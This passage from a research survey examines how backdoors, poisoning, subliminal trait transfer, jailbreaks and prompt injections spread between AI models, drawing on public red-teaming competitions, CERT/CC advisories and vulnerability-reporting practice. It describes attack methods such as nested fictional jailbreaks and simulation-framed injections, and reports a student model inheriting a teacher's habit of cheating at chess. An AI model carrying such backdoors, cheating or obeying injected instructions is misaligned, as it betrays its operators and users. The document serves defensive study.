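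In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this more systematically by changing one shared property at a time. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers published the training data and its order. For every student, they trained a control on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The table shows how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among those students.

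| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither starting weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia family, but different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
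| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred in every row, more often than chance would explain, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. But it was far stronger within a single model, and the medians for the other rows overstate the typical result because they leave out the many runs that failed. A few pairs were much more exposed than the median suggests, including one in which a student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points.

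Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next piece of text, instead of from the text itself. Sharing a base did not consistently increase transfer, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is largely because the list includes a probability for "bear" even where the text mentions no animals. When the team removed animal names from the calculation in one version of the test, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Even so, a firm that trains on another model's probabilities can't rely on a different base for protection.

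Traits can pass between models more easily through data that carries more meaning than number sequences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that a trait can pass to a different model when the questions used to generate the training data cover many subjects.

A backdoor can spread from one model to another in a similar way to a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student with the same base model on number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training, 20.2% with other women's names, and 0.0% with men's names. In another test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games,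 compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that didn't cheat. In both tests, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next pieces of text.

Searching the training data for the trigger or the bad behaviour wouldn't have revealed either flaw, but there may be other ways to limit the effect. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier researchers traced it to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different continuations, and leaving those positions out of training mostly removed it. This method requires access to the teacher, which a firm that buys or downloads generated data may not have. These results, and the finding that distillation increases jailbreak transfer, are a reason to record which models produced a system's training data as well as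 which model supplied its weights.

### Poisoned documents in common training data

Poisoned text can give the same backdoor to models that share no weights. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

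Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the pieces a tokeniser cuts text into. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

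Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. A large developer therefore can't assume the volume of its training data will protect it.

The main experiments used a harmless, easily learned behaviour, and the figure of 250 may not apply to other behaviours. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. When they continued training a poisoned 6.9-billion-weight model on only clean data, a different backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, even though the trigger had worked almost every time at the start.

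*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that outsiders could get material into such collections. Some data sets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who later controls an address can change what people download. Others include copies of Wikipedia made at predictable times, and a copy can preserve a malicious edit that volunteers remove minutes later. Souly and colleagues report the paper's estimate that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection for training language models. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-weight model.

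Two firms that name the same data set may not have the same data. Suppose an attacker places 300 poisoned pages on sites in a public collection in May. A firm that downloaded the collection in March has none of them. Three other firms download it in June. The first trains on all 300 pages. The second uses a quality filter that rejects pages containing gibberish. The third removes duplicates, so if the 300 pages are copies of one another, it keeps only one, which is probably too few to have any effect. If every page is different, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the third firm may keep them all.

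To judge its exposure, a firm therefore needs the date of the poisoned version and a way to identify the documents, such as their addresses or digital fingerprints. It can then count how many remained after its own filtering. Even a high count shows only that the model could have learned the backdoor, because later training may have removed it.

RAND, a US research organisation, judges that vulnerabilities in training data present the greatest overall risk to generative AI systems, because poisoned or unverified data can leave lasting weaknesses that spread across deployments. Its report, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), identifies 31 classes of vulnerability across system components, from training data and tokenisation to the user interface. Its ranking of components is based on structured analysis and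 doesn't give the probability that any particular model has inherited a flaw.

Government bodies list many of the same routes but do not rank them this way. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) lists poisoned data, malicious models, malicious add-ons and poisoning through merged models. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) names the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as risks at several stages of an AI system's life.

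### Tokenisers and architectures

A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build from a sample of text before they train the model. If the sample contains a string that rarely occurs in the model's own training data, the string can get its own entry but the model never learns how to use it. The best-known example is a Reddit username in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which led GPT-3 to give bizarre answers when people asked it to repeat the name. Land and Bartolo found such *under-trained tokens* in many language models in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024).

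A developer who reuses the tokeniser also reuses the entry, but the new model may not have the flaw, because it learns the string normally if its training data contains it often enough. Sharing a tokeniser is therefore a reason to test the affected entries, which is easily done by asking the model to repeat each one. A model with a different tokeniser would split the string differently and would be unlikely to have this problem.

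A backdoor can also be part of the architecture. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this for image classifiers in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) by adding a path to the network's design that responds to a trigger whatever the learned weights are. The backdoor survives even if a user retrains the network from scratch. This is an exception to the earlier finding that a shared architecture is weak evidence of shared exposure. It is also closer to an ordinary software bug, because the flaw is in the code that defines the network, where a firm can look for it and remove it.

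### Tracing an undocumented lineage

Inherited flaws are easiest to trace when developers record which models and data they started from, but even careful records can be wrong. Tang and colleagues planned to use published versions of Pythia that were supposed to have different starting weights. They found that the starting weights were the same, so they had to train new versions for their experiment.

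If both models' weights are available, a firm can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model and its descendant remain much closer than two models trained separately. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap in internal representations when they compared fine-tuned versions of one Llama model with independent models. Someone could hide a model's origin from a simple comparison by rearranging its internal units, which doesn't affect its answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) develops statistical tests of whether two models started from separate random weights, including one meant to work despite such changes.

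Comparing weights can miss other relationships, such as distillation from another model's answers or training on the same poisoned documents. If a commercial model is available only through a website or programming interface, outsiders have to look for indirect signs. The service's token counts may reveal its tokeniser. The results of Tan and colleagues also suggest that attacks built on a model's true parent should work better than attacks built on other candidates. Neither sign proves a relationship, because unrelated models can use the same tokeniser and attacks also transfer between models with no common ancestor.

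If a report gives a backdoor's trigger, a firm can test its model for the backdoor without tracing the model's ancestry. It should test the compressed version that its customers use, with the same system prompt, and repeat the test after any merge or further training. Without the trigger, the firm would have to rely on a detector. Cui and colleagues tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It caught 99% of the inputs that contained their most durable trigger, but also flagged 10% of clean inputs. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, a million inputs would produce 99 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones.

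## Evidence from deployed systems and public competitions

Attackers usually don't know a commercial AI service's training data or architecture, so they have to build the attack on another model and hope it transfers. Laboratory experiments mostly use targets that researchers can inspect. Evidence about commercial systems comes from tests on image-recognition services and from two competitions in which members of the public attacked language models for prize money.

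### Commercial image-recognition services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They built the attacks on small classifiers they had trained themselves on about 5,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They applied 180 combinations of source model and attack method to the same 200 photographs, which gave 36,000 altered images. They also ran the experiment with classifiers that label faces as male or female.

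Deciding whether an attack had worked was hard, because a commercial service returns several labels with confidence scores, drawn from its own, much larger vocabulary. Amazon's service, for example, gave a picture of a baseball a higher score for "sports" than for "baseball". The team therefore listed by hand the labels that counted as correct for each class, and ignored labels with low scores. The table gives average results for the object photographs.

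| Service | No correct label returned | Source model's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Alibaba's service did best on one measure and almost worst on the other. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on ten classes and a hand-made list of labels. The rates also count every altered image, including images that a service would have mislabelled even without the alteration.

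Several laboratory findings did not hold on commercial services. Demontis and colleagues had found that attacks transfer better from simpler source models. Mao and colleagues found that, on the commercial services, the depth of a ResNet source made no difference for objects, and among VGG networks the 16-layer version did about 8 percentage points better than both shallower and deeper ones. The results disagree partly because Demontis's group measured complexity by how much the loss varies, while Mao and colleagues counted layers. An earlier study had also found that attacks built on VGG networks transfer far better than others, but no family of source models had a consistent advantage on the commercial services.

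Adversarial training of the source model had greatly increased transfer in some laboratory experiments, but here it raised the rate by about 1 point for objects and lowered it by about 2 points for faces. Pre-training the source made attacks on objects about 2 points worse at removing the correct label but 2 points better at producing the source's wrong label. If pre-training simply made the source more like the target, attacks should have improved on both measures. Mao and colleagues conclude that "similarity" between models is not a well-defined concept, which is a reason for caution about predicting transfer from any single similarity score.

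One laboratory finding did hold: quick attacks that follow the gradient once transferred better than attacks that take many small steps.

The team also tested almost random noise, raising or lowering every pixel value at random by a tenth of the brightness scale and drawing new patterns until one fooled the source model. These patterns removed the correct label 39% of the time on Google's service, 37% on Baidu's, 25% on Alibaba's and 17% on Amazon's, all well above the averages in the table. The comparison is uneven because many of the ordinary attacks made much smaller changes. Still, this result complicates the others most, because some apparent transfer may just be a service's sensitivity to noise.

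### The spring 2025 competition

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited the public to attack 22 language models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored. Each model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could use tools such as a patient database or an online shop. Across 44 scenarios, participants tried to make agents break their operators' rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. They could type an attack into the chat or hide it in material the agent would process.

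Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. According to Gray Swan, success rates ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model.

The organisers then used a stricter automated judge to select up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models. The maximum was 4,840, so nearly every combination supplied five attacks and the easily attacked models did not dominate the sample.

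The results form a grid with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. Each cell gives the share of the source's attacks that worked on the target. A row shows how widely attacks found on one model transfer, and a column shows how exposed one model is to attacks found on others. The diagonal cells show how often attacks worked again on the model they were found on. Each pair of models has two cells, one for each direction of transfer, and their values can differ greatly.

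Attacks that had beaten robust models tended to work on less robust ones too. Attacks that had beaten OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had some of the highest transfer rates. The o3 result calls for some caution because o3 was added late, when participants already had a stock of working attacks, so some of the attacks counted for o3 may have been developed on other models.

Susceptibility was also lopsided. Weaker models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks from almost every source.

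Attacks also transferred well between models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* interprets this as a sign of shared weaknesses. However, models from the same provider weren't always similarly robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable capabilities, but attacks succeeded at substantially different rates.

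In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou, a co-author of the study, put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. He concluded that a prompt injection that works in the wild "probably affects your agent deployment as well". This claim is too strong for any single attack, since at these rates at least half the attacks fail on a given model. It is more reasonable when an attacker has many attacks to choose from. When the organisers tried ten of the selected attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios.

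### The competition published in March 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Each attempt was a prompt injection hidden in material such as an email, a web page or a code file. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

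In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its reply met the remaining criteria in only about half of those cases. An attack may therefore have been scored as a failure only because the reply revealed the harmful action.

To test transfer, the organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They replayed these 2,679 attacks once on each of the 13 models and on two others that had not taken part. Models that can't process images received only 2,449 of them. The table shows the reported results for particular source models.

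| Source of the attacks | Attacks in the sample | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

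The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". This is accurate for models at the extremes of robustness, such as Qwen and Opus. Between models closer in robustness, attacks did sometimes transfer from the less robust model to the more robust one. Attacks found on GPT-5 and Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more robust than either.

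The evidence that models in one family share weaknesses is mixed. Apart from attacks found on Opus itself, only those found on its sibling Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on Opus more than 10% of the time. Attacks found on Haiku 4.5, another sibling, did not. The attacks found on Sonnet may have done better because Sonnet was harder to break than Haiku, rather than because of the family connection. Two generations of one family can also differ greatly. The full set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

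Dziemian and colleagues found 63 closely related attacks, all from one participant, that presented the conversation as a simulation. Together, they succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Because the wording varied slightly, this shows that the template transferred easily, but not that a single unchanged attack worked on all nine models.

### How much of the lopsided pattern is arithmetic

Some of the difference between the two directions would appear even if attacks that work on robust models were no different from other attacks. Suppose a team tries the same 1,000 attacks on two models. Eighty work on the weak model and five on the robust one, including four that work on both. The transfer rate is 80% from the robust model to the weak one (four of five) and 5% in the opposite direction (four of 80). Whenever two models are tested with the same attacks, both transfer rates count the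 same shared successes, so the ratio between them equals the ratio between the attack success rates on the two models, which here is 16 to 1.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The fact that attacks transfer more often from robust models to less robust ones can't establish this, because the same pattern would appear between any two models that share some weaknesses and differ in robustness. The size of the transfer rates from more robust to less robust models is better evidence. If Opus's weaknesses were unrelated to those of other models, attacks found on Opus should have worked on other models about as often as any other attempt, at most 8.5% of the time. Instead, they worked 44% to 81% of the time.

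A low upward rate also reveals little about whether two models have anything in common. Most attacks fail on a robust model, so an attack found on a weak model will usually fail there too.

### Limits of the competition data

Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. The "source model" of an attack is the model on which someone submitted it successfully, so it may not be the model on which they developed it. Participants probably brought their best attacks to the most robust models after those attacks had worked elsewhere. If so, some of the attacks that appear to transfer from Opus to weaker models had worked on weaker models before anyone tried them on Opus.

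The models added only for the replay avoid much of this problem, because nobody could have adapted an attack to them during the competition. In 2026 these were Gemini 3 Pro, on which 16% of the attacks worked, and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without a reasoning step, on which 35% worked. The Kimi figure is less independent because the competition had included a reasoning version of the same model. The attacks selected in 2025 also worked on two models that were not in that year's competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

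The scenarios may also explain some of the transfer. In the main rounds, participants broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If every model was easiest to manipulate in those 13, attacks from them would work well on other models regardless of the attacks' quality. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would help separate the effect of the scenario from that of attack quality.

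The sample of Opus attacks is also small. With 44 attacks, a transfer rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The margin is wider if several attacks use the same idea, which is likely because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Opus also received fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 12,000 compared with 19,600), although Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it.

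Each attack ran only once per model in the replay, and many failed when repeated on their own source model. Transfer rates should therefore be compared with the source's own repeat rate rather than with 100%. If 50% of attacks work again on the source and 45% work on the target, the target is almost as exposed as the source.

The organisers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded against one of the models, so the average success rate for each target depends on which models those attacks came from. Of the replayed attacks, 344 had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 against Opus. The average success rate on Opus was 2.5%, but this includes those 44 attacks, at least half of which worked again. Without them, the rate would be at most about 1.7%. A sample with more attacks that had succeeded against robust models would have produced higher averages for most targets.

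Selection matters even more for the 95 attacks that the organisers released publicly. The organisers chose them because they all worked on Qwen and none worked on the closed models, so the set can't show how often attacks on Qwen, or on open models in general, transfer to closed ones. A tester who found that the 95 attacks failed on a closed model would learn very little.

Neither competition can separate the effects of shared data and shared architecture. Models from one provider may share both, as in the open model families, and the developers of the commercial models don't disclose enough about either.

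The conditions also differed from ordinary use. In the 2026 competition, participants could see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked for providers' safety filters to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A product's safety filter might block an attack that transfers to the underlying model.

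### Using the source model's robustness to judge exposure

These results make the source model's robustness the most useful fact for a firm that reads about a new prompt injection. If the attack beat one of the most robust models, a firm with a weaker model should assume that it is exposed until its own tests suggest otherwise. A firm can give lower priority to an attack that has worked only on a much weaker model than its own, but it can't ignore the attack, because the replays tested fixed wording and a real attacker can adapt it.

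To apply this, the firm needs a recent measure of both models' robustness against the same kind of attack. General capability is a poor substitute. In the 2026 competition, models' scores on a test of difficult science questions correlated only weakly with the success rate of attacks (−0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2, although the two models had similar science scores.

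These measurements go out of date quickly. Reflection is an AI developer whose model Beam was included in a later Gray Swan challenge. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the prompt-injection competition up to August 2026 but gives no source-by-target results for those rounds. The published grids therefore cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

Reflection tried one fixed prompt injection on 11 open models, including its own. In one set of tasks, the attack succeeded 43.4% of the time on Inkling 1T, 17.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, 3.1% on Beam and never on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A warning about "DeepSeek models" would therefore have misled users of V4.1 Flash. The injection came from a public benchmark, and some developers may have trained their models to resist it, so a low rate is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks.

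Gray Swan also tested Beam with an automated prompt-injection attacker trained against Claude models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution in using those results to compare models, since such an attacker may be better at finding weaknesses in some models than in others.

Vulnerability to an attack can depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. When Reflection added a short instruction telling agents to treat retrieved material as data, not commands, the attack success rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% on Inkling 1T and from 32.5% to 5.2% on GPT-OSS-120B. Two firms that run the same weights could therefore have very different exposure to the same attack, and each would need to test the attack with its own instructions, tools and filters in place.

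## What published reports and reporting forms say about other affected models

Firms usually learn of a new attack from a public advisory, a database entry or their supplier, and only then can they test it on their own systems. A firm can compare its own models with the affected ones if the notice lists the models on which the attack worked and how often it worked, but few notices include both.

### Two advisories from CERT/CC

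CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a note in March 2020 about a flaw in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights to lower its loss. CERT/CC attributed the flaw to the training method, so it notified no vendors and named none as affected.

The note based its warning on published research and gave three examples. Attackers could make speech-recognition software transcribe a recording as any text they chose. They could also use specially made eyeglass frames to make face-recognition software mistake one person for another, and stickers on a closed road course to make a Tesla change lanes. These systems differ enough to justify a warning about the whole class. The note's formal definition is harder to defend. Under that definition, an attacker can obtain any wrong label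 with a change smaller than any chosen limit, but for most inputs, a small enough change does not alter the network's answer.

A deployer whose product contains such a network can conclude that some altered input will probably fool it. CERT/CC recommends adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. But the deployer can't learn from the note whether a particular image that was altered to fool another company's model would also fool its own model. A firm that uses decision trees might think itself safe because the note covers only models trained by gradient descent, although Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow had shown in 2016 that attacks transfer to decision trees too.

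Many buyers couldn't tell whether the note covered their product because, as CERT/CC observed, vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use. CERT/CC also entered no values for the factors that determine a flaw's severity, so the note has a severity score of 0. That would put it at the bottom of any list sorted by score.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) names many services but gives very little evidence. It describes one jailbreak that places a fictional scenario inside another, and one that starts by asking the model how it should not reply. The text lists eight services as affected by the first and seven as affected by the second. The text, the vendor statuses further down the page and the note's machine-readable file disagree about which services are affected.

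| Service | Affected, according to the text | Vendor's status on the page | Entry in the machine-readable file |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral | By both jailbreaks | Unknown for both | None |
| Copilot | By both | No entry | None |
| Meta AI | By the first only | Unknown for both | None |
| DeepSeek | By both | Not affected by the first, unknown for the second | Not affected by the first |

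DeepSeek's statement partly explains the conflict. The company argued that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reported example, so no real information had leaked. It accepted that the example was a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections. "Not affected" therefore seems to reflect DeepSeek's view of what counts as a vulnerability, and isn't evidence that the jailbreak failed.

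The machine-readable file makes this worse. In it, CERT/CC says that its advisories support only two statuses, known to be affected and known not to be affected, which would account for the missing vendors. The file lists the eight services only in ordinary prose. The only vendor in its structured entries is DeepSeek, with the status "not affected", so a program that checks a firm's suppliers against those entries would not alert a customer of any of the eight services.

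CERT/CC gave no model versions, test dates, numbers of attempts or success rates in the note, and no results for the same harmful requests without the jailbreak. It also described the wording both as "almost the exact same syntax" across services and as "the exact same syntax". If the reporters reworded the prompts for each service, the note is evidence that the services share a weakness but not that an unchanged attack transferred.

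A customer of a service named on CERT/CC's page could conclude that someone had reported jailbreaking it by the spring of 2025. The customer would still have to test the current version, because CERT/CC said various vendors had changed their services in response. CERT/CC also mentioned statements from various affected vendors, but the page reproduces only DeepSeek's. A firm whose model isn't listed has good reason to test it, since the same method reportedly worked on products from eight companies. But the firm can't tell whether its model is likely to have the weakness, because CERT/CC called it "systemic" without proposing a cause.

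Three months earlier, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) had named a single model. The difference between the two notes may only reflect how many services each reporter tried, but a reader who compares them might think that the earlier jailbreak worked only on ChatGPT-4o.

### What reporting forms collect

Some of these gaps start with the form used to report a flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, incident databases, security organisations and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The forms ranged from 7 fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, to 53, on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

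Longer forms don't always collect more kinds of information. CERT/CC's form had 23 to 29 fields, depending on the reporter's answers, and covered 13 of the categories in the survey, while OpenAI's form had 7 fields and covered 11 categories.

Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter accessed it, since local laws can matter. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. The missing version is the most serious omission for someone judging another system's exposure. In the replays from the 2026 Gray Swan competition, prompt injections worked far more often on one generation of Gemini Pro than on the next, so a report that named only "Gemini" would not show this difference.

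The survey compared the forms using about 30 categories of information. One category covers other components or infrastructure that the flaw affected, and another covers how widespread the flaw is. No category is specifically for the results of trying the same attack on other models. Suppose a researcher tries a jailbreak on six models and succeeds on two. The four failures would be useful to firms that use those models, but the researcher would have to think to mention them in a free-text field.

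Longpre and colleagues built a system, FLARE-AI, to reduce this fragmentation. A reporter completes one form, with 6 required fields and up to 30 in all, and can then send the resulting machine-readable report to several developers, databases and coordinators. When the reporter selects an affected model, the system automatically adds that model's developer to the suggested recipients. It does not automatically add the developer of a similar but untested model, who will receive the warning only if the reporter or another recipient passes it on.

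Their example record describes an attack that recovered part of a language model's weights through OpenAI's programming interface. The field for the affected system contains GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the specific results in the description are for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A person who reads the whole record can notice the mismatch, but software that searches the system field for "ada" would miss the record. Users of GPT-3.5-Turbo would receive a warning even though the record gives no separate result for that model.

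The system field in the example is a list, so it apparently could have included all three models. The record also rates the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", without specifying whether that means among models, users or attempts. The example is only an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often real reporters make such mistakes, but the format evidently doesn't prevent them.

The example has no entry for the model's parent or its training data either. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's API. A firm using a fine-tuned model would therefore already have to know which models it was derived from and search for each one by name.

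### Whether reports reach other developers

Even a complete report is useful only to those who receive it, and some companies have no way to receive one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. It found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

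The companies fell into three groups. The 46 "proactive" ones, typically model developers, say which AI reports they accept. The 115 "silent" ones, typically makers of generative AI applications, accept reports but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. Application makers often build on someone else's model, so they are especially likely to inherit a flaw. But a researcher who finds a flaw in one of their products would often not know whether the company wants to hear about it.

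When policies address AI, their scope depends on the type of attack. Piao and colleagues report that model extraction, which means copying a model by studying its answers, was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 80% for adversarial examples, 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. These can't be shares of all 264 companies, because most of their policies don't mention AI. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models and three of the companies treat it as out of scope, official channels may record only two affected models.

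An accepted report doesn't always get a response. Piao and colleagues write that Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single imperceptible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their commercial language systems. Boucher's group received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at that time.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems and found that 8 had some process for coordinating with other organisations, including one form each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But they found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when other models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. Although the survey could have missed private sharing, a reporter can't rely on it. Researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers repeatedly asked Longpre's group where to report them, and the answer was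 often to use several systems with different requirements.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Developers may receive some warnings this way, but the agreement is only among members, so a company that just deploys one of their models still depends on its supplier to pass warnings on.

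### What the law requires developers to report

Legal reporting duties won't necessarily help identify other affected models, because most of them concern harm that has already happened. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, with data up to June 2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for requiring incident reports that describe harm and impact rather than the underlying security problem. A regulator could then learn who was hurt but not which weakness the attacker used, and would have little basis for working out which other systems share it.

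Article 73 of the Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The main duties for such systems have not yet taken effect. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. It requires the state's reporting system to collect the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a short description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires the date, the reasons and a short description. A developer could mention other affected models in the description, but neither law lists them as required information.

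The OECD has proposed a common framework that some countries, including the Netherlands, already use to share information internally. Its 29 fields covered more categories of information than any of the other 11 systems in the survey by Longpre and colleagues. Bieringer and colleagues object that none of the fields focuses on attackers or their ability to exploit weaknesses. A report that follows the framework can detail who suffered and how, but still omit what another operator would need to repeat the test.

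### Whether models should have CVE numbers

People have an established way to report which products are affected by a flaw in ordinary software. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and a description. This works for AI applications too. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, lists a CVE record for prompt injection in GitLab, a software development platform. The flaw affects versions from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, as well as early releases of 17.7 and 17.8. An administrator can tell whether the record applies by checking the installed version.

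People disagree about whether models should get CVE numbers too. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that they should not. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA would therefore ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks one of those guarantees, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE number to help users find and fix it.

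For jailbreaks, adversarial examples and model extraction, NVIDIA's answer to both questions is almost always no. The model is processing inputs as its developers trained it to, and any model is open to these attacks if access to it is unrestricted. Giving each model a separate number would add no information. NVIDIA places the fault in the application that gave attackers too much access or failed to detect their inputs. It compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application that passes on unsafe queries.

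The comparison with SQL injection is the weakest part of the argument, because a programmer can fix an application that is vulnerable to SQL injection. According to David C., prompt injection has no equivalent fix. An application can reduce the risk, but if he is right, a CVE record filed against the application might never list a fully fixed version.

NVIDIA asks whether a problem is specific to one model, and the answer differs between a class of attack and an individual attack. Every current language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, but the fixed injection that Reflection tried on several models sometimes worked on DeepSeek V4 Flash and never on V4.1 Flash. A record of that difference could have helped a firm decide whether to upgrade.

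These tests also support NVIDIA's emphasis on the application. Adding a short instruction cut the attack's success rate on Inkling 1T to almost nothing, so a record that listed the model only as "affected" would have greatly overstated the risk for some users. Exposure depended on both the model and the software around it, so a CVE record covering only one would have been incomplete.

NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model with a backdoor planted by poisoning its training data. The tampered weights are then a particular file that people can identify and track. But Cui and colleagues found that some backdoors survive fine-tuning, so a record that listed only the original file could miss many affected systems. The record would also need to cover the model's descendants, which may be private.

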